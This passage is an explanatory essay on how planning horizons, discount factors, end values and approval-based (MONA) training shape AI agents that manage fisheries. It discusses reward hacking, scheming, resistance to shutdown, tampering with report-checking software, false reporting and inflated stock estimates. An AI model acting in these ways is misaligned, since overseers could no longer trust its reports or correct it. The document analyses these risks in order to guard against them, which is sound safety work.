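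Google DeepMind, where Farquhar and colleagues worked, assessed limited planning horizons in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper concludes that myopic training with approval greatly reduces the opportunities for reward hacking, though a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. Simpler forms of myopic training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many uses.

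The assessment is less favourable to agents that deliberately optimise less, for example by choosing at random among their best few options. According to the assessment, this is likely to reduce performance too much, because it weakens all of an agent's planning. It also recommends more experiments on how much each safety method reduces performance.

### Objections to myopic training

An overseer may reject good plans as well as bad ones. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. Similarly, the agent that protected an ecosystem near a tipping point might have been scored badly by an official who didn't see why it spent so much early on.

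Farquhar and colleagues reply with two proofs. If the approval score equals the true long-run value of the state that an action leads to, MONA finds the best policy. If the score instead equals the value of that state under an expert's own policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent can therefore do better than its overseer, but how much better depends on how accurate the overseer's forecasts are, and they are often poor for resources that change slowly.

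In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo questioned whether myopic training makes agents safer. To train a capable agent this way, an overseer has to predict which actions lead to valuable results. If more power would help, the overseer will tend to approve of actions that gain it. An overseer who can recognise harmful power-seeking could also penalise it in ordinary training. Ordinary training is also more practical because a regulator can wait to see how a quota turns out instead of having to judge it in advance.

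Defenders of myopic training answer Ngo's objection by arguing that people can judge the method as well as the result. An official who wants a full lake might still reject a plan to bribe the fishery inspectors. If the reward were based only on the fish count, someone would have to discover the bribe afterwards. This answer works as long as the overseer can recognise the bribe in the plan. If the overseer approves anything that seems likely to produce more fish, Ngo's objection still applies.

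Another objection is that training with a short horizon may still produce long-term goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training doesn't ensure myopic thinking. Carlsmith argues that training an agent to pursue long-term goals makes scheming (faking good behaviour in training to gain power later) more likely, whether the training uses long episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term optimisation. MONA's approval could make scheming more likely, because it rewards steps that serve distant ends.

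Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might cheat for reasons that its training didn't reward. They did show that MONA can remove a bad habit, by using it to train an agent that always blocked the camera to do the task properly. But this agent's cheating was visible in its behaviour throughout, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that hides its goals.

An agent with purely short-term goals might also act for the future because of how it reasons. In the button game, suppose the agent believes that its earlier and later versions will all choose as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if they all refuse, each gets 0. The agent therefore refuses, although it puts no value on later episodes. This concern applies to agents that can reason about copies of themselves, not to a program that turns a fish count into a quota.

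### Gambling when resources run low

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have a limited budget and must stop when it runs out. These agents can't lose more than they have left, while the people they work for may have to cover the rest of the loss. When an agent has little budget and little time left, its best choice can be a gamble that those people would reject.

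In one of their games, a player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The silver coin normally has the higher average payoff, but a player with only $1 can lose only $1, which raises gold's average payoff in the first round. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an average final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start, because a player who goes broke early misses too many later rounds.

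Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on this game. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose gold when the game lasted three rounds and silver when it lasted ten. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver even in the three-round game. The other two models always chose silver. The researchers describe this as a qualitative check, not a statistical result, but it suggests that better reasoning can make the problem worse.

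The same thing can happen with a depleted fish stock. Suppose a safe quota yields 10 tonnes a year, while a risky one yields 30 tonnes but has a 50% chance of destroying the stock. The table shows the average total catch for each first choice, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards and doesn't discount.

| Years left | Safe quota first | Risky quota first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 t | 30 t |
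| 2 | 40 t | 45 t |
| 3 | 55 t | 52.5 t |

An agent with a rolling horizon of two years would choose the risky quota every year, and the stock would have about a 3% chance of surviving five years. An agent with a rolling horizon of three years or more would choose the safe quota every year. The people who depend on the fishery have a much longer horizon than either agent.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that larger penalties for disaster don't help in their model, because they have no effect on an agent whose budget has run out. An owner can instead raise the reward for safe outcomes, but this works only if some available action avoids the disaster entirely. Lengthening the agent's horizon can also help, although the safety argument is for a shorter one.

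### A quota program and a general agent

There is little reason to worry about power-seeking in a program that only sets quotas. Its one action is to choose a number, and its training simulator usually contains fish and catches but no money, officials or off switch. Farquhar and colleagues note that training in a simulator gives an agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. A quota program trained this way has no opportunity to learn to resist shutdown, even at γ = 0.999, and a higher γ mainly changes how many fish it leaves in the water.

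An agent with a short horizon could still learn to exploit its own data if developers kept training it on real records. For example, if its reward depended on a fish stock estimate based on trawlers' catch rates, it might favour quotas that kept those rates high while the stock shrank. An independent survey of the stock would be a better safeguard than a low discount factor, which would also encourage overfishing.

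A general agent has many more options. Suppose a fishing company tells one to maximise its catch over 20 years, and gives it an email account, a budget and permission to run code. The agent could buy competitors' licences, lobby for higher limits or alter the software that checks its reports. Some of these moves would take years to increase the catch, so an agent with a horizon of a few weeks would have much less reason to make them.

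*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an agent that can do many things in a short time might seek power even when it has better ways to reach its goal, because it can do both at the same time. It adds that simple rules of thumb could lead to power-seeking without any explicit planning. If so, shallow planning would only partly protect against power-seeking.

Power can also benefit an agent quickly. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated fishery, false reports removed most of the group so fast that they would have been worthwhile for an agent with a horizon of only three rounds.

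*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests another safeguard, giving AI systems well-defined tasks and limited resources. It argues that this would sacrifice little, because most of the work people want from AI needs expertise more than full autonomy. A fishery agent could recommend quotas based on their effects over the next century without having access to a bank account or the monitoring software. These restrictions guard against both quick and slow schemes, and let the designer choose γ to suit the fishery. A capable general agent might find a way around them, so a short horizon could be worth its drawbacks as a second barrier for such an agent.

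## Can a short-horizon agent look after a long-lived resource?

A short horizon gives an agent managing a fishery less to gain from resisting correction, but also less reason to leave fish in the water. People can avoid this conflict by keeping the horizon short and rewarding the agent for the fish left at the end. For a simple stock, this works as well as an infinite horizon if the reward values the remaining fish correctly.

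### One stock, several horizons

Take the fast-growing stock from earlier, with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes and a growth rate (r) of 0.4. Suppose each tonne caught is worth 1, fishing costs nothing and the agents don't discount.

An agent that plans for one year catches every fish, because fish left in the water add nothing to its total. An agent that plans for 30 years leaves 500 tonnes in the water every year until the last, when it catches all 600. That final catch adds 500 tonnes to its total compared with leaving 500 again, but whoever fishes next loses a catch of 100 tonnes a year forever.

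Suppose an agent plans two years ahead and replans every year. Each plan is to catch all the remaining fish in the second year, so the best first-year catch is the one that maximizes the total over both years. That catch leaves 500 tonnes in the sea, the stock at which growth peaks. A year later the agent replans and again puts off catching everything until the following year. If the stock starts below 500 tonnes, the agent closes the fishery until the stock recovers. An agent with an endless horizon would do the same.

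A one-year agent can also do this if it earns an end value of w for each tonne in next year's stock. With x tonnes before the harvest and E tonnes after it, the agent's total is

(x − E) + w × [E + 0.4E(1 − E/1,000)]

which is highest at

E = 500 × [1 − (1/w − 1)/0.4]

| Agent | Left in the water | Yearly catch once settled |
|---|---|---|
| Plans one year, no end value | None | None |
| Plans 30 years, then stops | 500 t, then none in the last year | 100 t, then 600 t in the last year |
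| Plans two years, replans every year | 500 t | 100 t |
| Plans one year, end value 0.71 or less | None | None |
| Plans one year, end value 0.8 | 188 t | 61 t |
| Plans one year, end value 0.9 | 361 t | 92 t |
| Plans one year, end value 1 | 500 t | 100 t |
| Plans one year, end value 1.2 | 708 t | 83 t |
| Plans one year, end value 1.67 or more | Everything | None |

The end value replaces γ in the escapement formula, so a one-year agent with an end value of 0.9 leaves as many fish as an infinite-horizon agent with γ = 0.9. Whoever sets the end value now decides how much the future matters, instead of the agent.

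Whoever sets the end value has little room for error when a stock grows slowly. The fast stock survives and the fishery stays open at any end value between 0.71 and 1.67. For the slow stock (r = 0.05), the range is 0.952 to 1.053, so an error of about 5% either empties the lake or closes the fishery for good.

The end value also removes a reason to resist shutdown. The one-year agent gets credit for next year's stock whoever manages it, so it loses nothing if it is switched off next year. The two-year agent does have a small stake in staying on. Starting from 600 tonnes, it can land 700 tonnes over two years if it stays on, but only 600 if it knows that people will switch it off after the first year.

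### Where the simple answer fails

Looking two years ahead is enough only because extra fish appear the year after the harvest. In Montealegre-Mora and colleagues' walleye model, only half the fish are mature at age six. Suppose natural deaths reduce a tonne of adults left in a lake to 0.9 tonnes by next year, but their young add 0.5 tonnes of catchable fish after six years. Leaving the tonne then yields 1.4 tonnes in total, but an agent that plans over fewer than seven seasons counts only the 0.9 tonnes, so it harvests everything.

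So does a one-year agent that assigns an end value of 1 to each tonne of catchable fish. The end value would have to include the young fish, which survey nets mostly miss.

Managing a badly depleted stock can also require a longer planning horizon. *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and colleagues, 2008) models an overfished stock with four levels, from almost extinct to recovered. Each season the manager can harvest, wait or pay to import fish, and every season below the recovered level is penalised. With γ = 0.9, the best long-run policy imports fish when the stock is almost extinct. An agent that looks only one season ahead keeps harvesting instead, and the stock never recovers. The agent must look at least eight seasons ahead to match the best policy.

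Chatterjee and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the loss from planning over a rolling horizon. The bound is multiplied by γ with each season added to the plan. At γ = 0.99, the plan must cover 459 seasons before the bound falls to the largest cost of a single season. A much shorter plan may do well in practice, but the designer has to test it to find out.

A fixed end value per tonne can lead a short-horizon agent to take all of a stock that has a tipping point. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2025) studies stocks that breed well above a threshold and poorly below it. Suppose the example stock grows at a quarter of its normal rate below 400 tonnes, and a new manager inherits 300. Closing the fishery would take the stock past 400 tonnes in five years, after which it could yield 96 tonnes a year. At γ = 0.9, that is worth at least 517 tonnes today, so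 an agent with an endless horizon would wait. A one-year agent with an end value of 0.9 takes all 300 tonnes, because the stock would have to grow by 11% in a year to be worth leaving, and below the threshold it never grows by more than 10%.

The best plan can also hold the stock exactly at the threshold, as this one does, so a small shock would push it below. To finds that if breeding improves again only at a higher threshold, recovery may take a long time or no longer be worth the wait.

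The agent also has to rely on an estimate of the stock. If every survey overestimates the stock by 20%, an agent that tries to leave 500 tonnes ends up leaving about 400. It still catches 96 tonnes a year, because the stock adds almost as many tonnes annually at 400 tonnes as at 500. But if the surveys overestimate the stock by 83% and it starts at 600 tonnes, the agent's first quota takes every fish.

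Rewarding an agent for next year's estimated stock also rewards anything that raises the estimate. An agent that could inflate a survey reading of 600 tonnes by 10% would get credit for 60 tonnes that don't exist, more than half a year's catch. A short horizon doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent gets the credit straight away. A regulator could follow MONA's rule of ignoring observed results, and base the reward on the stock that the regulator's own model predicts from the quota instead of the next survey. The agent could then exploit errors in the model, but people can inspect the model beforehand.

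### What each design asks of people

End values are one of at least five ways to make up for a short horizon or to limit the power of a long one.

| Design | How the future enters | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| End value or target | A price or a required amount for the stock left over | The right price or amount |
| Floor | A stock size below which fishing stops | The limit, and surveys good enough to enforce it |
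| Approval | An overseer's score for each decision | Forecasts of the long-run effects |
| Review date | A quota that expires | New data, and the will to act on it |
| Adviser | A long-range plan with no power behind it | The decision itself |

Hydropower schedulers have long used end values, called water values, for the water left in a reservoir when the plan ends. Some fishery models also use end values. *Mathematical model for sustainable fisheries resource management accounting for size spectrum* (2026) presents a model for planning one season of river fishing, with a term for the conservation value of the remaining spawning fish. The modeller chooses the weight of that term.

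A manager can also require a certain amount of fish at the end of the plan instead of pricing it. In *Mid-term bio-economic optimization of multi-species fisheries*, Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues (2025) plan about ten years ahead for several species at once and fix each final stock in advance. In their earlier work without such a target, the plans moved away from the steady stock as the end approached. A survey can check a target in tonnes more easily than a price, but the target may be impossible to meet. The slow stock needs about 28 years without fishing to grow from 200 to 500 tonnes, so no ten-year plan starting at 200 tonnes could meet a 500-tonne target.

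### Floors that hold and floors that leak

Many fisheries already have floors in their harvest control rules, which fix the permitted catch in advance for every estimated stock size. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues' version of Canada's default rule allows no fishing when the stock is below 40% of a reference size. Above that, the share of the stock that may be caught rises steadily until the stock reaches 80% of the reference size, then stays constant.

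When the researchers tuned the rule for the largest total catch of walleye, the floor fell from 0.73 to 0.42 kilograms per hectare. The tuned rule allowed full fishing only once the stock reached 2.13 kilograms per hectare, compared with 1.45 under the default, but the catch was then 63% of the fish instead of 13%.

A one-year agent fishes down to the floor every year, so the floor becomes its target. On the fast stock, a floor of 500 tonnes gives the full catch of 100 tonnes a year. A floor of 200 tonnes, which might be a sensible emergency limit for a patient manager, gives only 64 tonnes a year.

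A manager who wants to keep at least 300 tonnes in the stock should stop fishing when the survey estimate falls below about 350, to allow for error. With a 10% standard error, as in the walleye model, a survey of a 300-tonne stock will give an estimate above 300 half the time, but above 350 only about one time in 20.

Designers sometimes use a penalty in the reward instead of a floor. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, warns that agents may then violate critical limits. A one-year agent gains 300 tonnes of catch by ignoring a 300-tonne floor, so a penalty worth less than that catch would not stop it.

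A constrained decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. The agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as the number of years below the floor, under a threshold. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies this approach to greenhouse climate control.

The limit is weak because it applies only to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the method doesn't prohibit individual violations. An agent could wipe out the stock at the start of one simulated run in 20 and still keep it above the floor in 95% of simulated years. The limit can also discount future violations, just as the agent discounts future rewards. If training discounts violations at γ = 0.99 with weekly steps, a permanent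 collapse that begins in five years counts only 7% as much as one that begins today.

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. The shield in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) simulates the proposed action followed by a cautious backup policy, and blocks the action if the backup couldn't restore safety within a set number of steps. In a fishery, the backup could be a closure, and the shield would block any quota so high that the stock couldn't recover within, say, ten years of closure.

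In their version, a planner then looks a few steps ahead for the best safe alternative, using the agent's estimate of rewards after those steps as the end value. Across 13 benchmarks, the shield intervened 76% less often than with the next best method, and the agents received 29% more reward. The safety proof assumes that the simulator predicts the next state exactly, which no fish population model can do.

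A marine reserve protects part of the stock without needing an estimate, because the agent's quotas don't apply inside it. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) models a reserve combined with a closed breeding season, and notes that the benefit to fishing grounds outside a reserve varies from place to place.

Any minimum set for the stock can conflict with a minimum set for income. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* finds that a policy of always approving just enough catch to keep the fleet in business works only if the stock isn't already in a critical state. If the fast stock's fleet needs 60 tonnes a year, the stock can recover as long as more than about 184 tonnes remain after the harvest, but it dies out if less remains.

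### Approval and review dates

In MONA, an overseer's approval replaces the end value. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the approval used in training could come from slow methods such as prediction markets or entire research projects. For a lake, biologists could spend months scoring possible quotas at different stock sizes before training began.

The overseer's scores may be too cautious or too vague. Heath's best agent avoided cheating but usually failed at its task, and Heath asks whether the learned approval restrained the agent or was too weak to teach it anything. Similarly, an official who approved only closures would prevent overfishing, but that wouldn't show that the agent could manage a fishery.

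Overseers also have their own time preferences. The European Commission proposed a 49% increase in the 2027 catch limit for central Baltic herring (The Brussels Times, *Baltic cod faces 88% by-catch cut under stricter EU fishing rules*, 2026). Ministers later agreed on a 71% increase, still below the level scientists recommended (The Brussels Times, *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*, 2026). They considered social and economic effects as well as the scientific advice. An agent trained on approvals like these would learn whatever balance the ministers struck between this year's income and later catches.

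Review dates leave more room to correct mistakes. Norwegian and Russian scientists now assess several Arctic stocks together, which an international council used to do, but they still follow the agreed harvest control rules. According to *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026), they give advice for one year at a time on cod and haddock and for two years on Greenland halibut. The group normally gives two-year advice on beaked redfish too, but cut this to one year while it revises its model of the stock.

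A review's usefulness depends on how quickly a mistake becomes visible. Suppose each example stock starts with 500 tonnes after the harvest and its quota is 50% above the maximum sustainable yield. The fast stock falls to about 400 tonnes in two years and is gone in the eighth year, so a two-year review would probably catch the error in time. The slow stock loses only 2.5% in two years, far less than a typical survey error, and about 13% in ten. Several reviews could pass before anyone noticed, but managers would still have decades to act.

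An agent's plan must not end at its review date. If an agent expects its authority to expire after two years and gets no credit for the fish it leaves, it will take all the remaining fish in the second year.

### A patient planner that only advises

A long-horizon planner can do less harm if people make the decisions, but they may ignore its advice. Cahill (2026) reports in *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters* that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has again advised a zero catch of cod in UK waters, and 29 scientists have urged the government to follow the scientific advice. ICES can only advise, and an automated planner in the same position would have the same limit.

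People are more likely to use advice they can check. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues use reinforcement learning to help design harvest rules, not to run the fishery. Their tuned rule has only three numbers and matched the neural networks on total catch, so a manager could adopt it without using the agent.

An adviser also needs enough data to give useful advice. In Rawat's simulated fishery, one planner estimated the growth rate from its own records and recalculated its policy every 25 periods. Over 500 periods, it earned only about 15 units less profit than the best policy, while the agent that ignored the future earned 753 less. But the planner's estimates took up to 100 periods to settle, or up to a century of records in a fishery with yearly quotas.

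### Checking a chosen setting

The quickest check is to convert γ to a yearly discount rate and compare it with the stock's growth rate. If the discount rate is higher, as it is for the fast stock at γ = 0.99 with weekly steps, the agent will empty the fishery unless fishing costs or an end value stop it. If the agent has both a discount factor and an end value, the designer should multiply them. With a yearly γ of 0.95 and an end value of 0.95, a one-year agent behaves as if the end value were 0.90.

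Then the designer can retrain the agent at several values of γ and see whether its quotas change. With yearly steps, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the fast stock's best escapement from 487 to 434 tonnes and its yearly catch by less than 2%, so the choice hardly matters for that stock. The same change reduces the slow stock's best escapement from 399 tonnes to zero. The tested values of γ should be close together, because a stock with a tipping point can survive at one value and collapse at the next.

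Testing the agent well past its training horizon also helps. Running CyclesGym's one-year fertiliser agent for five years exposed a loss that a one-year test would have missed. A fishery agent trained on 30-year episodes should be tested over at least 60 years from several starting stocks, including depleted ones.

If the agent's inputs include the number of years left, the designer can also hold that number fixed. An optimal agent for the fast stock takes everything in the last year of the countdown, but if the countdown always shows two years left, the agent leaves 500 tonnes every time. This turns a plan with a fixed end into a rolling one without retraining.

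All these tests rely on the simulator's growth rate, so the designer should repeat them with a lower one. With an end value of 0.8, the one-year agent leaves 188 tonnes if r is 0.4 and none if r is 0.2.
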